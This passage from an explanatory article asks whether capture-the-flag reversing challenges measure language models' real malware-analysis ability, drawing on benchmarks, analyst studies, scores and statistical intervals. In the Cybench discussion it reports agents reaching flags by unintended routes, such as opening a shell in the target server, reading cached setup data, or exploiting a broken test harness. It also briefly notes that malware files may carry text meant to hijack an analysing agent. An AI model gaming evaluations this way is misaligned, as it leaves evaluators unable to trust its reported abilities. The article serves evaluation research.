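# Capture-the-flag reversing challenges as a measure of real-world reverse engineering by language models

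## What is a reversing challenge, and what does a malware analyst do?

Reverse engineering software means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. Security staff do it to look for flaws in closed-source products, inspect the firmware of routers and cameras, and find out what malicious software (malware) does to the computers it infects. People also do it for sport. In a capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, the organisers set security puzzles that each conceal a secret string, the flag, and teams earn points by submitting it. A reversing challenge is a CTF puzzle in which the solver finds the flag by reverse engineering a supplied program. The term also covers crackmes, which are practice programs that accept only the correct password, serial number or file.

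Researchers now give the same puzzles to language models. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe reversing challenges as the standard proxy, or stand-in test, for the reverse-engineering ability of AI agents. They reason that the puzzles require the skills of real reverse engineering, that a computer can check the answer, and that researchers can alter a puzzle without changing its difficulty. They acknowledge that the puzzles lack the scale of real firmware and the open-ended goals of a real investigation.

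That concession matters for anyone who reads a score as a sign of what a model could do in paid work such as production malware analysis. Malware analysts establish what a malicious file found in use does, how to detect it, and how sure they are of their findings. Test designers use the term predictive validity for how well test scores forecast performance on the real task. Judging whether success at reversing challenges forecasts success at malware analysis requires some knowledge of what each involves.

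### From source code to machine code and back

Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into machine instructions, the numbers that a processor executes. This removes the comments and most of the names that described what each part was for. A disassembler turns the numbers back into readable instructions, one by one. A decompiler goes further and reconstructs something like the original source code, usually in a form close to the language C.

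A decompiler's reconstruction can be wrong. In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019) watched sixteen experienced reverse engineers, one of whom spends most of his time in the Hex-Rays decompiler. Some of his friends think this is a mistake because disassembly doesn't have the same errors. He says Hex-Rays goes wrong only in specific ways, which he has learnt to spot. For example, he says a loop that seems never to end is probably a decompiler bug.

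Static analysis means reading a program without running it. Dynamic analysis means running the program in a controlled setting and watching it. Analysts do this either in a debugger, which can pause the program at any instruction and show its memory, or in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what the program does to files, settings and the network.

A program's author can make both kinds of analysis harder. Packing stores the program in scrambled form and restores it only when it runs. Obfuscation makes code harder to read without changing what it does, for example by adding branches that never execute. Some programs also check for a debugger and change their behaviour if they find one. These techniques don't prove bad intent. *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips* (Zeltser, 2026) advises analysts to challenge an AI agent that calls packing or anti-debugging malicious, because legitimate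 software uses both.

### A crackme worked by hand

Take a small Linux program that asks for a password and prints either "Correct" or "Wrong".

The solver first runs `file`, a standard utility that identifies the program as a 64-bit x86 executable with its symbols stripped, so its functions have no names. The solver then runs `strings`, which lists the readable text in the file. The list includes the prompt and the two messages but no password.

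The word "Correct" is the way in. A disassembler shows which instruction uses that text, and a few steps back from there sits the branch that chooses between the two messages. Once the solver has given the variables sensible names, the decompiled check comes to this:

```c
if (length(input) != 3) return wrong();
for (i = 0; i < 3; i++)
    if ((input[i] ^ 0x5A) != stored[i]) return wrong();
return correct();
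```

The prefix `0x` marks a number in base 16, where two digits make one byte. The sign `^` means XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. The program XORs each character of the input with 0x5A and compares the result with a stored byte. The stored bytes are 0x39, 0x2E and 0x3C. A solver who enters "9.<", the text these bytes spell, will fail because the program XORs the input before comparing it.

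What remains is to run the check backwards. XOR undoes itself: if the input XORed with 0x5A gives the stored byte, then the stored byte XORed with 0x5A gives the input. For the first byte, 00111001 XOR 01011010 is 01100011, which is 0x63, the code for the letter c. All three:

```
0x39 ^ 0x5A = 0x63 = c
0x2E ^ 0x5A = 0x74 = t
0x3C ^ 0x5A = 0x66 = f
```

The solver runs the program, types "ctf" and reads "Correct". That is the end of the job.

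The solver can also get the same answer dynamically, by running the program in a debugger. If the solver types "aaa" and pauses the program at the comparison, the debugger shows 0x3B in place of each letter a (0x61). XORing those two values gives the key, 0x5A, so the solver doesn't need to read the arithmetic. If the program had asked for a serial number computed from a user name, one right answer might not have been enough. The solver would then write a keygen, a script that produces a valid serial for any name.

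Benkraouda and colleagues divide the work on a reversing challenge into eight stages, and even this toy example involves all of them. The player triages the file, maps its surface with a disassembler, follows the control flow to the check, recognises the transformation, identifies it as XOR, states the condition a valid input must meet, builds the solver and produces the flag.

Actual test items can be very close to the toy example. For *CrackMeBench*, David and Gervais (2026) generated twelve crackmes for language models, each with 17 to 54 lines of source code. One 29-line crackme stores an encoded byte array that the solver must decode by reversing an XOR and a bit rotation. Others hide the check behind misleading branches, decrypt it only at run time, or implement it in a tiny invented instruction set. David and Gervais state that *CrackMeBench* is not a benchmark for malware analysis.

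### How an agent uses the same tools

An agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop, reading their output to decide the next step. The harness is the software that supplies the agent's tools, sets its budget and scores its work. In CrackMeBench, the model's commands run on an isolated Linux system with no network connection. At the start, the harness adds a list of the installed tools to the model's instructions. These tools include `file`, `strings`, the decompiler Ghidra, the debugger gdb and Z3, which finds values that satisfy a set of conditions. At each turn, the model returns one shell command, and the harness runs it and sends back the output, shortened if it is too long.

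The loop ends when the agent submits an accepted answer, gives up or reaches its limit, in this case five minutes and three submissions. The correct answers stay outside the isolated system so the agent cannot read them. On the toy crackme, an agent could run much the same commands as a person, then perhaps compute the XOR with a line of Python.

Malware analysts connect agents to their own tools in a similar way. Zeltser, who created REMnux, a Linux toolkit for malware analysis, lists integrations that let an agent read code in Ghidra, drive a debugger or search a log of what a program did. He would delegate triage, decoding scripts and first drafts of detection rules and reports, and leave verification and conclusions to the analyst. He also wants the agent to run inside a contained lab, since a malicious file may include text meant to hijack the agent.

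### What a malware analyst does with an unknown file

A malware analyst receives a file with no puzzle description and no guarantee that it hides anything. For *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis* (2021), Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues interviewed 21 professionals from 18 companies about how they analyse such files. Most of them analyse between 5 and 20 samples a week, so they start with triage, deciding whether each file is worth anyone's time. The analyst computes the file's hash (a short fingerprint of its contents), extracts text, internet addresses and domain names, may run the file in a sandbox, and compares the results with records of earlier malware. Variants of known malware get lower priority. Ten of the 21 put newer malware first, and one explained that malware often stays active for only hours, or days at most.

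The text in a packed file and its calls to the operating system make no sense until the analyst unpacks it. Seven of the interviewees run the program and let it unpack itself, three work through it in a debugger, and two send it to an automated service. Three said that unpacking teaches them nothing useful about the malware. A puzzle author may make unpacking the whole point of a challenge, but for these analysts it is more of a step they have to finish before they can study the malware.

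A real case illustrates the later steps. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published *BRICKSTORM Backdoor*, an analysis of a backdoor, a program that gives intruders lasting access to a victim's machines. The report covers eleven samples, most of them written in the language Go. The eight original files are between about 6 and 27 megabytes each and are statically linked, which means that each contains its own copy of the library code it relies on.

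The analyst therefore has to separate the author's code from library code that thousands of harmless programs share. Two of the people Votipka and colleagues observed used a service that labels well-known functions. Another avoids any function that a hundred others refer to, assuming that the compiler added it. Another suspected that a piece of malware used the Blowfish cipher, so he downloaded a public version, ran both on a file of zeros and compared the outputs. The comparison would also show whether the malware's author had modified the cipher.

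The analyst next works out what the program can do, such as record keystrokes, take screenshots or open a command line for someone far away. Running it is the quick way to find out, and 15 of Yong Wong and colleagues' interviewees keep such runs under five minutes. But a program may run fully only under certain conditions. When BRICKSTORM starts, it looks for a particular environment variable, a named setting that a program inherits from whatever launched it. If the variable is missing, most of the original samples check whether they are running from a particular system directory, and quit if they are not. An analyst who launched one from a desktop folder would probably see very little. Reading the code reveals the condition, which the analyst can then satisfy or patch out. According to the agencies, the samples let intruders run commands and manipulate files, some relay traffic deeper into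 the network, and a self-monitoring function reinstalls the program if something disrupts it.

The analyst then extracts the configuration, especially the addresses of the command-and-control servers from which the intruders direct the malware. Most of the original BRICKSTORM samples hid key strings with XOR, as the toy crackme does. These strings included the addresses of public servers that the malware uses to look up internet names over an encrypted connection. The arithmetic is no harder in malware than in the crackme, but nobody has told the analyst that a hidden string exists, and no "Correct" message confirms that the analyst has found the last one.

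After working out a sample's behaviour and configuration, the analyst looks for related malware. One interviewee compares the sets of Windows functions that samples call, because these stay fairly constant within a malware family. Fourteen of the 21 interviewees told Yong Wong and colleagues that it is still difficult to decide whether a file is a variant of a known one.

The analyst then has to turn the findings into detection rules that help people who will never open the file. A YARA rule describes a file by its contents. For example, a rule in CISA's *MAR 251132.c1.v1.CLEAR* (2025) lists byte strings and matches any file that contains all of them. A Sigma rule describes suspicious events in a computer's logs. The analyst needs strings and events that will also appear in the next version of the malware but not in harmless software, which means judging what the malware's author is likely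 to change.

The analyst's last step is to write a report. Zeltser's published template opens with a summary and a snapshot of the sample, which records the malware family and the analyst's confidence in that identification. The 42-page BRICKSTORM report covers file data, behaviour, detection rules and advice. Its publishers "assess" that actors sponsored by the Chinese state use the malware, and say they do not know how the intruders first got into the web server from which they moved to other systems. The publishers added three more samples two weeks after the report came out.

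Few analysts do all of this for every file. Yong Wong and colleagues grouped twenty of their interviewees by what they extract. One collects hashes and addresses for blocklists, twelve identify malicious activity, and seven reconstruct the tactics of the attackers behind it. How deep the analysis goes and when it can stop depend on its purpose. "Malware analysis" therefore covers several jobs, and a reversing score could predict performance in one better than in another.

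### How experienced reverse engineers proceed

There is some evidence that puzzles and malware draw on a common method. Votipka and colleagues asked each of their sixteen participants to recreate a recent piece of reverse engineering on a shared screen. Five showed malware, three showed practice challenges because their real work was confidential, and the rest showed applications, firmware or system software. The same three phases kept appearing:

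- Overview. The engineer seeks a broad picture of the program. Fifteen of the sixteen listed its text strings and its calls to the operating system, and seven ran it to see what it did.
- Sub-component scanning. The engineer skims the promising functions for recognisable patterns, such as a constant that belongs to a known algorithm, and forms hypotheses.
- Focused experimentation. The engineer tests a hypothesis, usually by running the code under chosen conditions (thirteen of the sixteen). Line-by-line reading was a last resort or a job for simple code, and nobody read more than fifty lines that way.

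The engineer returns to scanning with the results of the experiments and repeats the loop until the goal is reached. The researchers were somewhat surprised to find that malware analysts and vulnerability hunters worked in much the same way. They differed mainly in what they looked for, with malware analysts focusing on network calls and vulnerability hunters on memory management. This similarity modestly supports using reversing challenges as a proxy for real-world work, since a toy crackme requires the same steps. The support is limited because the sample is small, the participants were retracing work they had already finished, and a shared sequence of steps does not show that someone who is good at short challenges is also good at longer real-world tasks.

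*RE-Mind* (Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger experiment that used only puzzles. It recorded 33 experts and 39 novices as they solved two CTF-style programs of 146 and 207 lines. Participants had to describe the input that makes each program print a success message. They had a disassembler but no decompiler or debugger. The screen blurred everything except the basic block (a run of instructions with no branch inside it) under the mouse pointer, so the researchers could time each look at a block.

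The two programs together had 155 basic blocks, of which 94 lay on the path to the solution. The median expert never opened 24 of the 155 blocks, compared with 6 for the median novice. Experts also dismissed about 22% of the blocks after a single look of under two seconds, compared with 7% for novices. Experts took 92 minutes on average and novices 340, but part of that gap exists because the researchers used solving time to separate the groups. The difference in skipping is more informative. It suggests that much of the skill lies in knowing what to leave unread, which analysts badly need to know when they face megabytes of library code.

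The two studies differ on how common it is to start with an overview. All sixteen of Votipka and colleagues' participants wanted a high-level view of an unfamiliar program, although five said they sometimes skip it when it is clear where the important behaviour starts. In the puzzle experiment, only 36% of the experts made a quick initial survey, defined as visiting 70% of the blocks in the first 30% of the time, and the fastest experts made none. One explanation is that a program of two hundred lines doesn't need an overview. If so, small challenges leave out a part of the work that grows with program size, and a solver could do well on them without being good at that part. Mantovani and colleagues expect surveys to be more common on larger programs, which they did not test. They also acknowledge that the blurred screen may have discouraged people from looking around.

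The two tasks differ in more than size:

| | Reversing challenge | Production malware analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find the flag, or an input the program accepts | Establish what the file does, how to detect it and how sure one is |
| Stopping point | The checker accepts the answer | The analyst judges that the findings serve the client's purpose |
| Program size | Often small: 17 to 54 source lines in CrackMeBench's generated tasks | Often large: about 6 to 27 megabytes for the original BRICKSTORM samples, library code included |
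| Known answer | Yes, the puzzle's author set it | No |
| Adversary | A puzzle author who wants the program to be solvable | A malware author who wants the analysis to fail and can release a new version |
| Deliverable | A string, a file or a keygen | Indicators, detection rules and a report with stated confidence |

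## Which capability evaluations use reversing challenges, and what do models score?

AI developers and government institutes test new language models for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. Developers publish many of their results in system cards, the technical documents released with a new model. For cybersecurity, these capability evaluations often include CTF challenges, and reversing is one category. The others are usually cryptography, web security, forensics (recovering hidden or deleted data), exploitation (taking control of a program through a flaw in it) and a miscellaneous category. Published results often don't separate the reversing score from the total, so readers can't tell how well a model reverses programs.

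### Why evaluators use puzzles

The main argument for CTF challenges is that they exercise real skills. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, write that "carefully chosen CTFs can serve as effective proxies for real-world hacking". They looked for tasks that test such skills, including some built on published vulnerabilities in real software. They concede that some challenges are toy puzzles, and that a challenge typically shows one skill in isolation while a real attack may chain several flaws. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, go further, claiming that well-designed challenges cover most real-world security scenarios. *EnIGMA*, which introduces an agent that uses interactive debugging tools, likewise describes the puzzles as imitations of real attacks.

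These arguments all rest on the supposed resemblance between CTF challenges and real attacks. Malware analysts rarely need to find and exploit vulnerabilities, so CTF challenges as a whole could be a good proxy for hacking even if the reversing challenges among them are a poor proxy for malware analysis.

Evaluators also like CTF challenges because a computer can mark them, so no expert has to read an explanation. Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024) add in *NYU CTF Bench* that a model must take a series of actions to get the flag, which they consider a more robust test than a multiple-choice exam. Ji and colleagues found evidence for this when they tested five models, including GPT-4o, on 3,992 questions built from write-ups, the explanations that players publish of how they solved a challenge. The models did well when the right answer was one of the options and poorly when they had to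 match a technique to a scenario themselves, so a quiz alone would have overrated them. This is a good reason to prefer flags to quizzes, but it doesn't show how flags compare with a malware report as a test.

Benkraouda and colleagues' other reason was that researchers can alter a challenge without changing its difficulty. CrackMeBench, David and Gervais's set of crackmes, shows how this might work. They generate tasks from templates, using a starting number called a seed to set the passwords, constants and lookup tables. A new seed produces a program with the same kind of check but a different answer, so a memorised password is useless. The difficulty probably stays about the same, but David and Gervais don't test this, because they report scores for only one set of generated programs.

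### Three public sets and their first scores

*Language Agents as Hackers* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) introduced InterCode-CTF, the oldest of the three best-known sets. Its 100 tasks come from picoCTF, a contest that Carnegie Mellon University runs for high-school students, and 27 of them are reversing challenges. Two of the researchers assembled the set in six hours and took 3.5 minutes on average to solve a task. GPT-4 had a Linux system with Python, a C compiler and the debugger gdb, and was allowed ten turns per task. It solved 40 of the 100 tasks, including 7 of the 27 reversing challenges. It found the flag within about four turns or not at all, and when its first idea failed, it tended to repeat the same command with small changes.

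NYU CTF Bench is larger and harder. Shao and colleagues took its 200 challenges from the 2017 to 2023 editions of CSAW, New York University's annual contest. The set includes 51 reversing challenges, 31 from the qualifying rounds and 20 from the finals. In one of the easier ones, worth 75 points on a scale that goes up to 500, the player must work out how to get the flag from a program that doesn't print it. For the reversing challenges, the model could run shell commands, use Ghidra to disassemble or decompile any function it named, and check whether a flag was correct.

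Each model had five attempts at each challenge, and one success counted as solving it. GPT-4 solved 5 of the 51 reversing challenges (9.8%), GPT-3.5 solved three, Claude 3 solved two, and the open models Mixtral and Llama solved none. GPT-4's percentages across all categories work out to 10 solved challenges out of 200, so half of its successes were in reversing. The reversing category is a little broader than its name suggests, because some of its challenges require the solver to find a vulnerability in a program and exploit it on a server.

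For Cybench, Zhang and colleagues sought recent, professional-level tasks and chose 40 from four contests held between 2022 and 2024. Only six are reversing challenges, while sixteen are cryptography tasks. They rated difficulty by first solve time, the time the fastest human team needed during the contest, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. This is a more objective measure than the points in NYU CTF Bench, which reflect the organisers' judgement before anyone had played.

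In the 2024 tests, agents used the command line of Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testing, and had one attempt of 15 turns at each Cybench task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the tasks, GPT-4o 12.5% and o1-preview 10%. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. These scores combine all categories, and only six of the 40 tasks are reversing tasks, so a model could fail all six and still score 85%.

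| | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | picoCTF | CSAW | Hack The Box, SekaiCTF, Glacier, HKCert |
| Level | High school | University | Professional |
| Total tasks | 100 | 200 | 40 |
| Reversing tasks | 27 | 51 | 6 |
| Tools | Shell, Python, compiler, gdb | Shell, Ghidra, flag checker | Kali Linux shell |
| Budget | 10 turns | 5 attempts | 15 turns, 1 attempt |
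| Best first reversing score | 7 of 27 (GPT-4, 2023) | 5 of 51 (GPT-4, 2024) | Not separated |

While building such a set, Zhang and colleagues also found that an automatic check needs supervision, because it records only whether the flag is correct and not how the agent got it. In one early run, an agent opened a shell inside the server it was supposed to attack, and another agent found the flag in cached data left over from the setup. Zhang and colleagues closed both routes after inspecting the runs by hand. They mention a similar case at OpenAI, where o1-preview completed a broken CTF task through a fault in the test infrastructure.

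### How the public sets filled up

InterCode-CTF became saturated in December 2024, meaning that the best models scored too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) report an agent that solved 81 of 85 tasks, including 25 of the 26 reversing challenges they kept. The agent used GPT-4o to choose commands and o1-preview to write a plan partway through, and it had 30 turns and five attempts per task.

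Better models account for only part of the rise from 7 of 27. With the original InterCode design, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks in one attempt and 43 in ten. When Turtayev and colleagues removed the planning step from their agent, so that GPT-4o worked alone, it solved 78 in five attempts, nearly twice as many in half the attempts. The original harness showed the model only its last five commands and cut each output to 500 characters. The new one kept the whole history, allowed more turns, included more tools, and had the model write down a thought before each command. These changes were simple, so the earlier score had greatly understated GPT-4o's ability.

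Turtayev and colleagues suspect that some of the tasks were in the models' training data, though they believe most of the improvement is real. Evaluators also disagree about which tasks are usable, so percentages from different papers describe slightly different tests. Turtayev and colleagues left out fifteen tasks, mostly because they depended on internet resources that were no longer available. Google DeepMind's earlier test of Gemini 1.0 used 81 tasks, of which the model solved 24. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) excludes ten tasks as faulty.

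Researchers still use the set to test weaker models. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) applies it to small language models that can run on an organisation's own hardware. The paper describes the hardest tasks as suited to junior cybersecurity professionals, whereas Turtayev and colleagues call the set high-school level. Because these labels differ for the same set of about a hundred puzzles, they are a weak guide to what solving a task shows about a model's ability to do professional work.

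Cybench took about a year longer to saturate. Anthropic runs 35 of its 40 challenges because of infrastructure limits, and averages the results of repeated single attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both scored 100% in 2026, and Anthropic now considers the benchmark saturated. The missing breakdown by category matters less at 100%, since a perfect score means that the model solved every reversing challenge in the subset, though there are at most six.

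### What developers and the UK institute use now

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has its own CTF tasks. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues noted that AISI and OpenAI both graded CTF tasks as high-school, university or professional level, and that neither had released its set. Keeping tasks private makes it harder for solutions to leak into training data, but it also prevents outsiders from checking what the tasks demand.

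By May 2026 AISI's suite had 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The security companies Crystal Peak Security and Irregular helped build the advanced tasks, which cover reverse engineering, exploit development, cryptographic attacks and unpacking obfuscated malware. Models had saturated the basic tasks by February. GPT-5.5 solved 99% of the practitioner tasks and 71.4% of the expert tasks, slightly more of the expert tasks than Claude Mythos Preview.

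Of the CTF sets described here, this one is closest to a malware analyst's work. GPT-5.5 failed more than a quarter of the expert tasks, but the reported averages are grouped by difficulty rather than skill, so we can't tell whether those failures were mostly in reversing, mostly in cryptography, or spread evenly.

AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling roughly every eight months, and in February 2026, every 4.7 months. The Decoder quotes AISI as saying that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend. AISI did not know whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

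As puzzles became too easy, evaluators added cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must break into. *Section 3*, an online digest of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, lists several of these tests. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of the private ranges from start to finish. It also completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that Anthropic estimates would take a human expert more than ten hours. It failed on a range that imitates industrial control equipment, and it found no new exploits in a properly configured system with up-to-date patches.

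AISI's Zero Energy range is a harder test of the same kind, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes the results from late 2026. The range simulates a research company with three separate groups of Windows systems and no deliberately planted route through them. An agent starts with a Kali Linux machine and no passwords, and must obtain the password hash of the research systems' administrator. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

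According to AISI, the successful models analysed protocols and operating-system internals, devised experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. Some of this work probably overlaps with reverse engineering. But the range has one goal and one result, so it produces no separate reversing score to compare with a CTF category.

Other replacements may not involve reversing at all. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic tested how well Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, finds and then exploits vulnerabilities, using an evaluation based on OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests open-source software for bugs. If the model works from the public source code, it doesn't need to reverse engineer anything. Anthropic also uses CyberGym, a benchmark that gives the agent source code for past vulnerabilities and asks it to reproduce them. These newer tests are closer to real attacks than the puzzles were,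 but in some ways they are worse measures of malware analysis, because malware almost never comes with its source code.

### CrackMeBench, a test of reversing alone

David and Gervais published CrackMeBench in May 2026, partly because broad CTF sets specify reversing poorly. Its main score comes from twelve generated crackmes. The other eight are public crackmes, which the benchmark uses only for comparison because online write-ups and comments may reveal the solutions.

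The generated tasks fall into an easier and a harder half. The easier half includes a password stored as plain text, a set of arithmetic conditions, a keygen and a check that detects debuggers. The harder half includes toy cryptography, a checksum built to hinder automatic solvers, and two more keygens written in Rust and Go. The public crackmes are by different authors and range from about 15 to 828 kilobytes. Most of the generated programs are about 14 kilobytes.

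An external program runs the original crackme with the submitted password or file and checks whether the crackme accepts it. For a keygen, it picks user names the agent has never seen and tests the serial that the script produces for each, so a script that contains only one correct serial fails. The agent gets no credit for explaining how the crackme works.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ran at the "xhigh" reasoning setting, alongside a preview version of Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each model had one run per task, limited to five minutes and three submissions.

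| Tasks solved | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, easier half (6) | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Generated, harder half (6) | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| All generated (12) | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| Public (8) | 3 | 2 | 1 |

GPT-5.5 averaged 109 seconds and an estimated $0.86 per generated task, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 208 seconds and $0.54, and Kimi K2 averaged 207 seconds and $0.14. With so few tasks, the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages.

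No model submitted a wrong answer in any run, and every failed run ended without a submission. The allowance of three submissions therefore made no difference, and the models' scores depended on whether they finished within five minutes. Kimi K2's only successful run on a public crackme finished five seconds before the limit.

With a time limit this short, scores depend on speed as well as skill. On the five public crackmes that defeated all three models, GPT-5.5 ran 23 to 27 commands before time ran out, while Claude Opus 4.7 ran 13 to 16. With another five minutes, Claude might have solved some of the challenges it failed. David and Gervais attribute the gap between the models mainly to working habits. GPT-5.5 tended to turn what it had found into a short script and submit the result, while the other two spent longer exploring. Some agents found the check but kept exploring until time ran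 out. The command counts don't rule out this explanation, since Kimi K2 ran more commands than GPT-5.5 on most of the failed tasks and still did worst overall. A run with a longer limit would help show how much of the gap is due to speed.

The keygen results suggest that standard library code added by the compiler makes a small program harder to reverse. All three models solved the C keygen in two and a half minutes or less. None solved the Rust version, and only GPT-5.5 solved the Go version, after 249 seconds. The tasks are similar and so are the source lengths (33 lines in C, 28 in Rust and 37 in Go), but the Rust and Go compilers add a large amount of library code, which brings the Go program to over 1.2 megabytes. This is only tentative evidence, because the algorithms also differ and there are just two such programs. It is consistent with the trouble that library code gives malware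 analysts in files like BRICKSTORM.

Results on the public crackmes support the same conclusion. Between them, the models solved three of the eight, all of which required a fixed password. No model produced a working keygen or an accepted file for any of the eight. The solutions may have leaked, but that evidently didn't make the tasks easy. David and Gervais attribute the failures to unfamiliar input formats, code added by the Rust language and other clutter that their own templates mostly lack. If this modest clutter lowers GPT-5.5's score from 11 of 12 to 3 of 8, a score on clean generated puzzles is a doubtful guide to performance on larger programs, at least under a five-minute limit.

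### What evaluators say a score means

Evaluators have often taken low scores as evidence of low ability, but later work has cast doubt on those conclusions. In 2023, Yang and colleagues concluded from GPT-4's result that language agents had rudimentary security knowledge but couldn't carry out multi-step tasks without further help. Google DeepMind took its low InterCode-CTF score as a sign of weak hacking ability. Turtayev and colleagues replied that the earlier studies had not elicited the models' full abilities, and called for stronger testing of dangerous abilities. Anthropic now treats its own results as a lower bound because Mythos Preview's performance kept improving as it was allowed to produce more text. A low score shows that a model failed with a particular harness and budget, but further experiments are needed to show that it couldn't have succeeded with others.

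High scores can lead readers to overestimate what models can do. Turtayev and colleagues claim only that models had passed the high-school level of offensive cybersecurity, and they recommend harder sets for further work. AISI gives many caveats for the Zero Energy result. It had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, some Windows protections were disabled, and a misconfigured router gave the agents a better starting position than intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design, warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

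The safeguards also affect defenders. SecurityWeek notes that Anthropic blocks Claude Opus 5 from scanning compiled programs for vulnerabilities and from generating exploits. A customer may therefore get less help with a compiled file than a score obtained without safeguards would suggest.

Equal scores may also leave a disagreement about risk unresolved. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, includes the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 equals Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to launch an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. The equal scores could mean that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, that GPT-5.5 is dangerous too, or that the benchmarks don't measure whatever worried Anthropic.

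David and Gervais make the most limited claims about reversing. They rule out malware analysis as a use of their benchmark, describe its tasks as compact and written from templates, and say that five minutes doesn't approximate an expert's session on the hardest public crackmes. All twenty programs run on Linux on ordinary 64-bit processors. David and Gervais want future versions to include Windows programs, firmware, mobile software, tasks with several files, and longer sessions.

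## How much can a few dozen challenges establish?

GPT-5.5 solved 11 of CrackMeBench's twelve generated crackmes, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7. Twelve different crackmes of the same kind might have given 9 and 8. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests treating the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen collection. The score is then an estimate of what the model would score on the whole collection, with a sampling error that depends on which questions were drawn. Halving that error takes about four times as many challenges.

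### The interval around one score

A 95% confidence interval shows how far off a score could plausibly be. If researchers drew many sets of challenges and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true solve rate.

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of p, the observed solve rate on n challenges. Miller recommends it for evaluations with many questions, but it is unreliable for small ones. For 11 out of 12, it gives 76% to 107%. For a model that solved all six of Cybench's reversing tasks, the interval would have zero width, which would imply that six successes prove the model never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 evaluations in which they knew the true solve rate. The usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions,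 and less often with fewer.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval is:

```
centre     = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )
```

For GPT-5.5's 11 out of 12, p is 0.917 and z²/n is 0.320. The centre is (0.917 + 0.160) / 1.320 = 0.816, and the half-width is 1.96 / 1.320 × √(0.00637 + 0.00667) = 0.170. The interval therefore runs from about 65% to 99%, so the result could have come from a model that fails a third of such crackmes or from one that almost never fails. Claude's 7 out of 12 gives 32% to 81%, and Kimi K2's 5 out of 12 gives 19% to 68%.

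Most other reversing sets are small too. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, count the reversing tasks in seven earlier benchmarks. Besides the sets already described, these include CTF-Dojo and CTFTiny, which reuse existing contest puzzles; AgentRE-Bench, which uses small purpose-written programs; and CREBench, which focuses on cryptography. The table adds InterCode-CTF, Spence and colleagues' SRE-Bench, and the 88 challenges on which Benkraouda and colleagues tested nine models. The last column gives the Wilson interval for a model that solves half the tasks, where the interval is widest.

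| Evaluation | Reversing tasks | 95% interval around a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 6 | 19% to 81% |
| CrackMeBench, generated | 12 | 25% to 75% |
| AgentRE-Bench | 13 | 26% to 74% |
| CTFTiny | 16 | 28% to 72% |
| InterCode-CTF | 27 | 32% to 68% |
| NYU CTF Bench | 51 | 37% to 63% |
| Reveree | 88 | 40% to 60% |
| CTF-Dojo | 123 | 41% to 59% |
| SRE-Bench | 262, built from 19 programs | 44% to 56%, if all are independent |
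| CREBench | 432, built from 48 programs | 45% to 55%, if all are independent |

A small set can still establish a large difference. GPT-4 solved 7 of 27 challenges on InterCode-CTF in 2023, which gives an interval of 13% to 45%. A year later, Turtayev and colleagues reported 25 of 26, which gives 81% to 99%. Luck with the tasks can't explain that gap. A few dozen challenges are less reliable for ranking models released within months of each other.

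### Two models on the same twelve crackmes

The intervals for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlap, but that doesn't settle whether one is better. Each interval allows for the chance that a model drew an easy or a hard set of challenges, but both models had the same set. A crackme that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so comparing the results task by task cancels out much of that luck. Miller recommends such paired comparisons wherever two models answer the same questions.

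David and Gervais publish the result of every run, which makes this possible:

| | Claude solved it | Claude failed |
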